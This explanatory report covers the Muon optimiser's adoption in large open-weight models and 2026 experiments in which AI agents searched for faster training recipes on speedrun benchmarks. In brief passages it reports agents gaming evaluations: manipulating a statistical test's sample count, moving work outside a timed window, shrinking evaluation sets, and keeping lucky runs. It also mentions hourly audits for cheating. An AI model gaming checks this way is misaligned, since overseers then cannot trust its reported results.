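Moonshot then trained Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion, for each token. At 1.2 trillion tokens, the researchers compared it with an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW. Moonlight scored 37.2 on the coding test HumanEval, against 29.3 for the AdamW model, and 19.8 on the mathematics test MATH, against 16.1. The two were almost level on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and the AdamW model did better on a set of reasoning tasks.

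The benefit partly disappeared when the optimiser changed between pretraining and fine-tuning. A model that used Muon in both stages scored 57.3 on HumanEval. A model pretrained with Muon and fine-tuned with AdamW scored 52.4, slightly below the 53.1 of a model that used AdamW throughout. A lab therefore can't judge Muon by trying it only on models already pretrained with AdamW, and if it pretrains with Muon, it may have to change its post-training code too.

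### The change that stabilised Kimi K2

In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters that uses 32 billion of them for each token. The company had chosen Muon based on the Moonlight tests, but ran into another problem while scaling up to that size.

In a transformer, each attention head compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others. Each comparison produces an attention logit, which determines how much one token influences another. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the largest logits quickly passed 1,000 when Moonshot trained a 53-billion-parameter test model with Muon. Logits that large usually cause spikes in the loss and sometimes make training diverge. Moonshot saw the problem less often with AdamW.

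Its solution, QK-Clip, checks each head after every Muon update. If the head's largest logit $S$ is above a threshold $\tau$, QK-Clip shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. In ordinary attention it multiplies both sets of weights by $\sqrt{\tau/S}$. With a threshold of 100 and a largest logit of 400, this halves both sets, and the logit falls to 100 because it depends on their product. Kimi K2's heads share part of their keys, so for that part QK-Clip shrinks only the query weights, to avoid affecting other heads.

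Only a few heads needed clipping. During the full run, the largest logit rose quickly to the cap of 100 and fell to a normal range after about 30% of the steps. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. This was strong evidence that Muon could work at trillion-parameter scale, but only with a fix that nobody had needed for the speedrun.

### Later users

Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, had also used Muon for GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, and kept it for GLM-5. DeepSeek switched from Adam in V3 to Muon in V4. In the United States, Arcee used Muon for Trinity Large, which it developed with Prime Intellect. The table shows the largest model from each of the four developers with documented use of Muon.

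| Model | Released | Parameters (used per token) | Training tokens | How it limits attention logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | QK-Clip |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | 28.5 trillion | Separate orthogonalisation for each head |
| Trinity Large | Early 2026 | 400 billion (13 billion) | 17 trillion | Normalised queries and keys |
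| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | Normalised queries and key-value entries |

Each developer controlled the logits in its own way. Zhipu originally orthogonalised one large matrix covering all of a layer's attention heads. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the company later split this into one matrix per head, so that heads could change at different rates. The logits then stayed stable without clipping. The split also recovered most of the quality Zhipu had lost by combining Muon with a more memory-efficient type of attention.

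In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) say they chose Muon because models trained with it learn more from each token than with AdamW and can use larger batches. They normalised queries and keys largely because of the logit problem that Moonshot had reported. They also trained two smaller models, with 6 billion and 26 billion parameters, as part of a scaling ladder, a series of increasingly large runs that tests whether a method still works before the largest run. The final runs of all three models had no loss spikes. Muon was not the only reason, because early attempts at the largest model were unstable until the team changed several parts of the design, including how it distributed tokens among the experts.

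*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits Muon with faster convergence and more stable training. Its larger model has more parameters and was trained on more tokens than any other model covered here. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes on the model, explains that normalising the queries and the stored keys and values made QK-Clip unnecessary.

### More accurate orthogonalisation

DeepSeek also changed the Newton–Schulz iteration. It runs eight rounds with Jordan's coefficients and then two with $a = 2$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = 0.5$. The last two rounds bring the singular values much closer to 1. In the earlier example, both values ended at 0.70. One of these rounds would raise them to 0.97, and a second would raise them to 1.00.

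In the code from *The Polar Express* (2025), the first round multiplies a very small singular value by about 8.3, compared with 3.4 for Jordan's coefficients. Later rounds use smaller coefficients, which settle at 1.875, −1.25 and 0.375. The code can directly replace the older routine, so a team already using Muon can try it with little work. Noah Amsel, who helped develop Polar Express, told the Simons Foundation that Microsoft Research uses it and that it is also used on "frontier-scale" language models, but the foundation's article doesn't name the models.

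It isn't clear how much this accuracy improves the final model. Liu and colleagues found that ten rounds gave more accurate results than five but didn't produce a better model, so they used five. In later tests at NVIDIA, exact orthogonalisation gave a slightly lower loss than 16 rounds with Polar Express coefficients. The small gain suggests that evening out the directions matters much more than doing it precisely.

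### Code for thousands of chips

AdamW is easy to divide among chips because it treats each parameter separately. Each chip can store and update an equal share of the parameters, even if that splits a matrix between chips. Muon orthogonalises whole matrices, so the chips have to exchange more data or divide the work differently.

In Moonshot's version, each chip gathers the slices of a matrix, orthogonalises the whole matrix and keeps only the part of the result it needs. Liu and colleagues estimated that this adds up to 25% to AdamW's communication, though usually much less, and reported no noticeable slowdown in their large runs. Like Lion, Muon saves memory by storing only one running average per parameter.

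*Dion* (2025) questioned whether this approach would work for much larger models. In theory, using Muon to train Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 would add only about 0.5% to the computation if no chips duplicated work. But Llama 3's set-up divided each layer among groups of 1,024 chips, and Moonshot's code would have made those chips repeat much of the same calculation. This would have slowed the run even if communication were instant.

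NVIDIA dealt with this in Megatron Core, its library for training large models, by giving each chip whole layers to update. If a matrix is too large for one chip, a lab can either have every chip in a group gather the matrix and repeat the calculation, which needs less communication, or divide the calculation among the chips and have them exchange results in every round.

With this code, NVIDIA measured how fast Kimi K2's design trains on 256 of its GB300 chips. Not counting the optimiser's own operations, each chip performed 1,051 trillion operations per second with AdamW and 1,029 trillion with Muon, about 2% fewer. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the rate with Muon was about 4% lower. Megatron Core is public, so other labs can use Muon without solving these problems themselves.

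### The 2025 comparisons

Two academic studies in September 2025 found a much smaller advantage than Moonshot had. Wen and colleagues trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned each optimiser by varying one setting at a time and keeping any change that clearly lowered the loss, until no further change did. They did this for six combinations of model and data size, then extrapolated the best settings to the largest model.

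The study compared models only at the end of training, because the ranking of two optimisers can reverse as the learning rate falls. The speedup from Muon and the other matrix-based optimisers fell from about 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times on the largest. Muon did best when data was limited, but two other human-designed matrix methods, SOAP and Kron, overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla amount of data.

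Wen and colleagues blamed many inflated speedups on poor tuning of AdamW. This is a less obvious explanation for Moonshot's figure, since Moonshot had searched for AdamW's best settings. The amount of training data may account for some of the difference, as Moonshot's comparison stayed close to the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

Semenov and colleagues compared 11 optimisers on models with up to 720 million parameters, training about 2,900 models in roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. They tuned each optimiser on runs near the Chinchilla length and generally kept the settings for longer runs. They found that AdamW did worse in long runs with the common setting $\beta_2 = 0.95$ than with 0.999, so a baseline that seemed standard could be too weak.

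The study confirmed that Moonshot's weight decay was important. It greatly improved the original Muon at every size the researchers compared. Moonshot's version was the best optimiser on a small model trained for 1 billion tokens with small batches. In longer runs, AdamW narrowed the gap and AdEMAMix took the lead. An optimiser that does well in a speedrun could therefore be less useful in a long run.

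These studies are good evidence that Muon is not generally twice as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, but their models were too small to test very large batches. A model with 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla amount of data trains on about 190 billion tokens. With batches of 134 million tokens, the size Trinity Large eventually used, that would be only about 1,400 steps.

### Evidence from larger runs

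With larger batches, a lab can spread each step across more chips and finish training in fewer steps. Above a certain size, however, increasing the batch no longer reduces the number of steps in proportion. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested whether Muon raises this limit. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens and a 72-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion. The table shows average scores on three groups of tests.

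| Model, optimiser and tokens per batch | Coding | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion, AdamW, 25 million | 62.2 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| 30 billion, Muon, 25 million | 62.2 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| 30 billion, Muon, 50 million | 63.7 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| 30 billion, Muon, 75 million | 61.9 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| 72 billion, AdamW, 25 million | 59.0 | 84.0 | 82.7 |
| 72 billion, Muon, 50 million | 63.5 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

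On the smaller model, tripling the batch size cut training from about 120,000 steps to 40,000, and most scores matched or exceeded AdamW's. On the larger model, Muon with twice the batch size reached a lower loss than AdamW but did worse on mathematics. Khona and colleagues also report that AdamW got worse at larger batch sizes, while Muon and SOAP still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens.

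The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers used a formula to transfer learning rates between optimisers and batch sizes, whereas Wen and colleagues had tuned each optimiser separately. AdamW might do better with large batches if tuned separately. The larger-batch Muon runs also started with small batches and increased them gradually, while the AdamW runs in the table used a constant size. Still, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW at the same 25-million-token batch size on the 30-billion-parameter model, so it kept an advantage at that scale.

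SOAP did slightly better than Muon in some of NVIDIA's tests, but it needs more memory and was harder to scale. Its standard code updates part of its calculation only every ten steps, using slightly old gradients. This caused oscillations that eventually died down in a model with 621 million parameters, but it made training diverge in one with 8 billion. Testing only the smaller model would have made the problem look much less serious. The researchers fixed it by using the current gradient at every step.

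A lab might therefore choose Muon even if the speedup at ordinary batch sizes were only 1.1. After the 2% to 4% loss of speed that NVIDIA measured, Muon would still save about 6% to 7% of the training time, and larger batches could shorten the run further.

### How far Muon had replaced AdamW

In July 2026, Khona and colleagues called Adam-style optimisers the most common in modern language-model pretraining. In August, *On MUON optimization* (2026) reported that the highest-scoring models with a disclosed optimiser all used Muon, one of its variants or AdamW, and that Muon and its variants were significantly overrepresented. These statements can both be true, because the first is about pretraining in general and the second is only about top-scoring models with a disclosed optimiser.

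The developers' own reports support the second statement for very large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Arcee all used Muon for their flagships. The switch was not universal, even among developers that publish their methods. NVIDIA's original Nemotron 3 Nano, the 30-billion-parameter model in its comparison, used AdamW.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the optimisers of their current flagship models, so there is no comparable evidence for them. Jordan now works at OpenAI, but that doesn't show that the company trains its models with Muon. By late 2026, Muon had replaced AdamW as the main optimiser in several of the largest open-weight models, but public evidence didn't show that it was standard across the frontier labs.

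## AI agents searching for better pretraining optimisers in 2026

Keller Jordan and others developed Muon by changing a small training program, running it and keeping the changes that helped. In 2026 several groups gave the same kind of work to research agents. The agents made small training runs noticeably faster, but mostly by combining and tuning methods that people had already published.

### Edit, train, measure, keep or discard

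Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a simple agent loop, in 2026. It works on nanochat, his small open-source project for training a chat model, and needs only one GPU, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026).

In this kind of loop, the agent reads the training code and the results of earlier experiments, then edits the code. A script trains a small model with the edited code and measures the model's validation loss. If the loss is lower than before, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else.

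*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem. Each edit is an action, the history of experiments is the agent's memory, and the reward is based on validation bits per byte, a form of the loss that doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits text. The system also stops unpromising runs early, which made its search up to 2.4 times as efficient. The paper proves that the loop converges to the lowest loss among the programs it can reach, but this guarantee is weak in practice because the search may not finish within a realistic budget.

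In a simple keep-or-discard loop, the agent may keep a useless edit after a lucky run, because results vary randomly between training runs. It may also discard two edits that each do harm alone but would help together.

### A speedrun for optimisers alone

In the original nanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete for the shortest training time on eight H100 GPUs and may change almost anything, including the architecture and the low-level code. Jordan's optimiser track, Track 3, fixes the model architecture and the data. Contestants can change only the optimiser and closely related settings, such as the initial weights, the learning-rate schedule and the weight decay. They compete to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in the fewest steps. Entries must also pass a statistical test, so that nobody can win just because a run's random choices were lucky. Most entries start from Muon, the track's reference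 optimiser.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) lists the model at 124 million parameters. Bai and colleagues count 162 million, probably because they include an output layer that the original GPT-2 shared with its embeddings. Each step processes 524,288 tokens, so a run of 3,290 steps uses about 1.7 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 19,000 times as many.

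The track scores optimisers by the number of training steps they need, regardless of how long each step takes. An optimiser that takes twice as long per step gets the same score, so a record on this track may save little or no compute.

### Two agents and 10,000 runs

For two weeks ending in mid-May 2026, Prime Intellect let OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) work on the optimiser track using its idle GPUs. Together the two agents made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. Claude's best recipe reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 needed by the best human entry.

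The table shows the fewest steps each agent needed at each stage.

| Stage | Codex | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| First session, working separately | 3,296 | 3,100 |
| First session, after exchanging notes | 3,205 | Not reported |
| Session that required novel ideas | No improvement | No improvement |
| Second session, with notes from earlier ones | 3,037 | 3,040 |
| Third session, after people had set a better record | 2,950 | 2,930 |

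Both agents' progress depended on reading the contest's past records and the code that other contestants had proposed. Neither agent reliably checked for new human entries during a session, however. Claude found Contra-Muon, a variant published by a contestant known as nilin, only because Claude had stopped working and looked up the latest proposals after Prime Intellect restarted it. Contra-Muon became part of both agents' best recipes.

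In the novelty session, every idea had to pass a check that it was new. The agents wrote up many ideas, but none improved on the baseline. This is fairly direct evidence that the agents were better at combining methods than inventing them. Some of their new ideas may still have been good, because the agents often tested carelessly. They didn't always retune the learning rate before testing a new optimiser, which could make a good method look poor. In the first session, they gave up on SOAP, a human-designed matrix optimiser, after tests like this. By the third session, both of the best recipes used SOAP for some weight matrices.

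The agents also had trouble connecting related methods. NorMuon evens out the rows of Muon's update after orthogonalising it, and MuonEq does similar scaling beforehand. Codex first tested MuonEq about 74 hours after it first tested NorMuon.

The agents added components more readily than they removed them. Jordan had advised Prime Intellect to include pruning rounds, in which the agents removed one component at a time to see whether it still helped. These rounds made up about 5% of the runs. In the last session, a thorough pruning round with some retuning improved Claude's record by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the best human entry.

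People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress, but some interventions changed the outcome. Early on, Prime Intellect had to tell the agents to keep improving on each new record instead of stopping once they had beaten 3,500 steps. Claude repeatedly stopped as if it had finished and waited for instructions, which lost about 22 hours in the first session. Codex almost never stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

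### Eighteen models without the internet

Prime Intellect ran a larger experiment in August 2026, with 18 models and no internet access, so the agents could no longer copy recent entries. Each run had a node of eight H200 GPUs. The agents started from a tuned Muon recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and they knew a better method existed. The best result claimed by a human at the time was 2,600 steps.

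Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps. The share of the gap that it closed was

$$\frac{3{,}290 - 2{,}726}{3{,}290 - 2{,}600} = \frac{564}{690} = 81.7\%$$

That is a 1.21x speedup over the starting recipe, compared with 1.27x for the human entry. The table gives results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* for seven models.

| Model | Fewest steps | Gap closed | Steps after 24 hours | Experiments | Days |
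|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 3,010 | 811 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 3,045 | 292 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, with Kimi Code | 2,974 | 45.8% | 3,135 | 713 | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3,180 | 427 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 3,160 | 963 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 12.3% | 3,205 | 189 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 3,234 | 185 | 1.1 |

The final ranking partly reflects how long each run lasted. Prime Intellect usually launched at least three runs per model, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising one. Fable 5 ran for three times as long as Opus 5 and made about half of its progress after the first day. At 24 hours, it was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, so the experiment doesn't show whether Fable 5 or Opus 5 was better over a single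 day. The gap between these two models and GPT-5.5 is too large for this variation to explain.

The agent software used to run the model may also affect the result. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with Prime Intellect's own agent software, 44 fewer than with Kimi Code, but this difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

### The eight-seed check

To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on seeds it couldn't change. A script accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, slightly under the official target of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a recipe with an expected loss of exactly 3.28 would pass by luck only about once in a thousand attempts.

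If the losses follow a normal distribution, those figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between seeds. Most of the improvements are also small. An agent that tries 20 useless edits, once each, can expect the luckiest to look about 0.0024 better than it really is. The eight-seed check catches most such errors. It is less strict for an agent that submits many claims, and because the eight seeds never changed, an agent could gradually fit its recipe to them.

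Prime Intellect introduced these rules because models in earlier experiments had gamed the statistical test, for instance by choosing how many samples to count. In August, a separate language model audited every run each hour. After hundreds of reports without a case of cheating, the company stopped the hourly audits.

The instructions gave the agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and most of the top results came from these runs. In 42, the agent also discovered that repeating a recipe with the same seed gives a slightly different loss, because GPU calculations aren't perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds. An agent that knows this can compare two recipes on a shared seed and detect smaller differences with the same compute.

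### What separated strong models from weak ones

Nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, and they differed mainly in how they tested them. The number of experiments doesn't explain the results, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many as Opus 5 and still needed 122 more steps.

Weaker models often rejected a whole family of methods after a single run. They treated crashes in their own code as evidence against an idea, and threw away gains that were too small to set a record by themselves. Grok 4.5 gave up on row normalisation twice because of its own scaling bugs.

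Stronger models had habits that addressed both weaknesses of the simple keep-or-discard loop. They repeated borderline results on three seeds and ran all eight only when a record seemed likely. They also returned to old results after the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning $\beta_2$, which controls how long past squared gradients influence the optimiser, under a new recipe. Kimi K3 found that a new form of normalisation had made two earlier additions useless, and deleted both. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing for pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. One late retest saved 31 steps.

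Some agents built small simulations before using more GPU time. Kimi K3's first attempt at SOAP ended with a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for its Muon recipe. Kimi K3 reproduced the failure on a simple quadratic problem and traced it to the running average of squared gradients, which no longer matched SOAP's coordinates after they changed. Resetting this average cut the loss to 3.57, but Kimi K3 rejected SOAP because Muon was still far ahead. This may have been a mistake, since SOAP had worked well in the May recipes.

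Kimi K3 also searched for better coefficients for Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration. In simulation, the new coefficients brought every singular value to within 0.1% of 1, whereas the usual ones left them between 0.68 and 1.13. The training run with the new coefficients ended with a loss 0.0021 higher than the run with the usual ones. This difference is within seed noise, so one pair of runs can't show that the more accurate version is worse. The result is consistent with Moonshot's earlier finding that more accurate orthogonalisation doesn't produce a better model.

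None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes included scaling gradients better, setting upper and lower limits on the size of weights and updates, keeping learning rates high for longer, and averaging weights near the end of training. All resemble published techniques. This surprised Prime Intellect, which isn't sure whether the models lack the ability to invent new methods or the contest rewards small, safe changes.

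Without internet access, the models could still use what they had learned in training. Newer models' training data may include more papers on Muon and its variants, so part of their lead could come from better recall. The company had also tried giving agents a tool to search for papers and found that they were slightly more creative without it.

### Smaller gains in other contests

Two other groups used the nanoGPT speedrun to test agents. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran six models on the original version, which measures training time. The company Intology built a benchmark, NanoGPT-Bench, from five months of human progress on the speedrun. The agents' gains in both tests were much smaller than Fable 5's.

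| Test | Starting point | Budget | Access to other people's work | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, May | Public optimiser track | 14,000 H200-hours for two agents | Public records and proposals | 2% fewer steps than people |
| Prime Intellect, August | Tuned recipe, 3,290 steps | Eight H200s for up to 8.7 days | No internet | 17% fewer steps than the start, 5% more than people |
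| METR | Record 78, at 85.56 seconds | $10,000 and five days per run | Code of the record, but probably not later entries | About 1.5% less time |
| Intology | Five months behind the human record | Eight H100s for about 2.7 days | No internet | Less than 10% of the human progress |

METR's agents started from code that was much harder to improve than the code in Prime Intellect's August test. People had been improving it for almost two years, so record 78 already contained most of the obvious improvements. It also included work by AI, and METR (2026) had counted four entries credited to AI agents by April. In Prime Intellect's test, known methods could save another 690 steps, and an agent could make rapid progress by rediscovering them.

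Results for models tested in both contests support this explanation. Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8.3% in the August test but saved only about 1.5% of the time in METR's. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.7% and about 1%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because one contest measures steps and the other measures time.

Access to other people's work seems to matter a great deal. In May, GPT-5.5 cut the number of steps to 2,950 with public records to read, thousands of training runs and occasional human help. In August, with no internet, 185 experiments and about a day, it cut the number only to 3,234. These conditions all changed at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

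METR retested every claimed improvement more than 40 times and found that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, the oldest models in the test, had made no progress and had only picked out lucky runs. The contest's maintainer reviewed Opus 4.8's and GPT-5.5's changes and would have accepted those responsible for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gains and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Opus 4.8's most valuable change shortened the training schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390 and gave more steps to the last stage. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster data-loading code, which doesn't change the learning algorithm. Other changes were too fragile to accept, such as freezing part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for training other models.

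METR also compared the agents' cost with that of people. It estimated from interviews with two leading contestants that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. At that rate, Opus 4.8 made more progress than people would have on the same budget up to about $3,300, and less on larger budgets. This break-even budget is very uncertain. It falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. The agents had 32 GPUs available at all times and spent most of their money on experiments, so a more economical set-up would lower their costs, but METR doubts that it would raise the largest speedup they reached.

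Memorised solutions can make agents look more inventive than they are. When METR started some runs from a much older record, it found that the models' training data included later solutions. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, from 2025, deliberately set an easier test. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received one record's code and tried to reproduce the next improvement, sometimes with hints that described it. Agents struggled even with this, so the 2026 results represent rapid progress.

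A speedrun on CIFAR-10, the set of tiny photographs used in several of the older searches, gave a similar result. The aim is to reach 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one A100 GPU. Fable 5 cut the best time by 7.6%, from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds. It had appeared to save 22%, but about two-thirds of that came from tricks such as moving work outside the timed period. The real gain came mainly from starting with smaller versions of the images, a technique long used on ImageNet but missing from public CIFAR entries. This is a change to the training data, so it isn't a new learning rule either. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the best solution.

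### An optimiser from a team of agents

*OPTScientist* produced a named update rule, RS-MR. One agent in its team proposes a hypothesis, a second turns it into several short optimiser programs, a third compiles and tests them, and a fourth scores them on their test results, novelty, memory use and stability. Candidates that do well move on to larger models, and the final choice depends on a longer training run.

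RS-MR starts with Muon's momentum $m_t$, makes the rows of the matrix similar in size, and then orthogonalises it. It also divides the matrix into blocks and reduces the update for blocks where the gradient disagrees with it. Leaving out a small damping step, the rule is

$$u_t = \text{orth}\big(\text{rownorm}(m_t)\big), \qquad a_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\cos(u_t, g_t)}{0.15}\right)$$

$$s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + 0.1\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\cos(m_t, g_t)}{\tau}\right), \qquad U_t = s_t\, a_t\, u_t$$

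$U_t$ is the final update and $g_t$ is the current gradient. The cosine measures how closely two blocks point in the same direction, from −1 to 1, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. For example, $a_t$ is 0.88 when a block's cosine with the gradient is 0.3, 0.5 when the cosine is 0, and 0.12 when it is −0.3. The slower factor $s_t$ uses a running average of a similar measure, and $\tau$ sets how sharply it responds.

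PowerSign and AddSign, which Google's automated search found in 2017, already gave more weight to a single parameter's update when its current gradient agreed with past ones. RS-MR applies this idea to blocks and combines it with Muon.

On a nanochat model with 1.1 billion parameters, about nine times the size of the speedrun model, RS-MR reached 0.7984 bits per byte, a 0.57% improvement on Muon's 0.8029. It needed only 0.39% more optimiser memory than Muon and was ahead at every check from step 250 to step 3,000.

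The comparison has two weaknesses. The run used only 3.15 billion tokens, about three per parameter, whereas the Chinchilla rule of thumb is about 20. AdamW also finished about 12% behind Muon, a surprisingly large gap given how close the two were in Wen and colleagues' tests at a similar size. AdamW's settings were probably poor for this task, and if Muon's were slightly off too, tuning Muon better could remove the 0.57% advantage. *OPTScientist* also acknowledges that RS-MR needs tests on larger models, longer runs and other datasets.

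### Twenty hours with one open question

Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, asked an agent the more specific question of whether Muon could learn better by using the memory it saves over AdamW. Muon stores one number per parameter, while AdamW stores two. The agent worked for more than 20 hours without human help and recorded over 40 experiments, changing one thing at a time. It used a language model of 124 million parameters and the public code from Semenov and colleagues' comparison of optimisers.

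The best version had about 5% lower perplexity than Muon and 8% lower than AdamW. A 5% drop in perplexity is a drop of about 0.05 in the loss, far more than the seed noise in the speedrun, and runs with other seeds gave similar results. Normalising the momentum before orthogonalising it accounted for about 3 points of the gain over Muon, and adding weight decay for about 2. The agent then found a version that had 4.8% lower perplexity than Muon without using the spare memory.

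The agent's use of weight decay was a rediscovery. Moonshot had added it to Muon in early 2025, but the agent's starting code lacked it. The normalisation may not be new either. The agent found three published methods that add normalisation to Muon, and compared its version with two of them. Zimmer and colleagues don't claim that the combination is novel, and call the results initial directions.

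They also describe mistakes that agents made before getting stricter instructions. One agent reduced the number of evaluation samples to save time, which happened to improve its scores and gave it an unfair advantage over the baselines. Others abandoned methods after simple bugs, as the weaker models did in Prime Intellect's test.

Three searches had now arrived at the same modification of Muon, normalising before orthogonalisation. Prime Intellect's agents adopted MuonEq from a public proposal, the OPTScientist team built row normalisation into RS-MR, and Zimmer and colleagues' agent tested several forms of it. This overlap suggests that the modification helps small models, but it is weak evidence of independent discovery because the agents had access to much of the same published work.

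### Changing the optimiser during a run

All these searches are for a recipe that stays fixed once training begins. In Reactive Optimizers, by contrast, the agent rewrites the optimiser during a run, for instance to stop a loss spike. Bai and colleagues designed the method for people who have the budget for only one serious run and no tuned recipe for their task. It uses language-model tokens to save GPU time and human effort.

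The October 2026 tests, with Opus 5.5 as the agent, included four variations on the optimiser speedrun. Three trained the speedrun's usual model on Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz text, and one used a quarter of the normal batch size. The agent started from a tuned Muon recipe and matched or beat the best of five recipes from the speedrun's leaderboard in every case. Those recipes were developed for English text and the normal batch size, so the results show how well the agent adapts to a new task, but not whether it would beat a recipe tuned for that task.

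The method also improved image generators. On LightningDiT-XL/1, the usual error score for generated images fell from 5.15 to 4.33, or from 2.18 to 1.83 with guidance, a technique that improves images during generation. On RAEv2-B, the score fell from 3.39 to 3.19. These gains are larger than the one on the Amharic language model, perhaps because researchers who design image generators seldom tune the optimiser.

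Most of these results are hard to separate from luck. In the new language settings, only the agent's Chinese and Thai figures are averages of three runs. Bai and colleagues averaged the weights over the last steps for the agent and one leaderboard recipe, but not for the other four recipes. Averaging the weights usually lowers the loss, so the fairest comparison in these settings is between the agent and the recipe that also used it.

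### Tests on larger models

Prime Intellect's results all come from the small speedrun model, and Zimmer and colleagues tested their agent's optimiser at only one size. RS-MR had the largest test of any of these agent-found optimisers, at 1.1 billion parameters. An agent scored only on short runs of a small model cannot detect problems like those Moonshot had to fix when it scaled up Muon.

OpenRSI, a project led by the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and an Amazon lab, plans to give agents a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size. In its sample task for optimiser design, an agent would try to beat AdamH, a variant of Adam, on six such models.

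| Rung | Parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 550 million | 2.9 billion | 17.6 |
| E1 | 837 million | 3.6 billion | 27.6 |
| E2 | 998 million | 5.0 billion | 31.0 |
| E3 | 1.4 billion | 10.6 billion | 302.5 |
| E4 | 1.9 billion | 14.8 billion | 286.2 |
| E5 | 2.5 billion | 18.6 billion | 2,932.1 |

One pass through the ladder takes about 3,600 GPU-hours, more than 80% of which goes to the largest model. The total budget of 18,432 H100-hours is therefore enough for about five full passes, or more than 1,000 runs of the smallest model. An agent would have to do most of its searching on small models and choose a few candidates to test on larger ones. If a candidate's advantage shrank as model size increased, as Muon's did in Wen and colleagues' study, this would be visible in the scores.

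The ladder would still leave out much of what happens in a frontier lab's training run. The ladder's largest model trains on about seven tokens per parameter, well below the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, and its batches contain roughly half a million tokens or fewer, whereas Trinity Large used batches of up to 134 million. As of the preview, OpenRSI had published the task's design but no agent results, and the details could still change.

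## AI-written losses and post-training methods, 2024 to 2026

The speedrun agents could only change the optimiser and its settings. In post-training, language models have also been rewriting the loss or the reinforcement learning update since 2024, and some of the resulting rules are new. However, agents that are free to choose how to post-train a model mostly work on the data and use a standard learning algorithm.

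### Preference losses written by GPT-4

Labs often post-train a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person preferred one answer to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a human-designed method from 2023, learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before this stage, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

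$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, $\rho$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The loss is a function $f(\beta\rho)$, where $\beta$ is a constant. DPO uses $\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$, which falls as $\rho$ rises. Other human-designed methods change only $f$. SLiC, for example, uses $\max(0,\, 1-\beta\rho)$.

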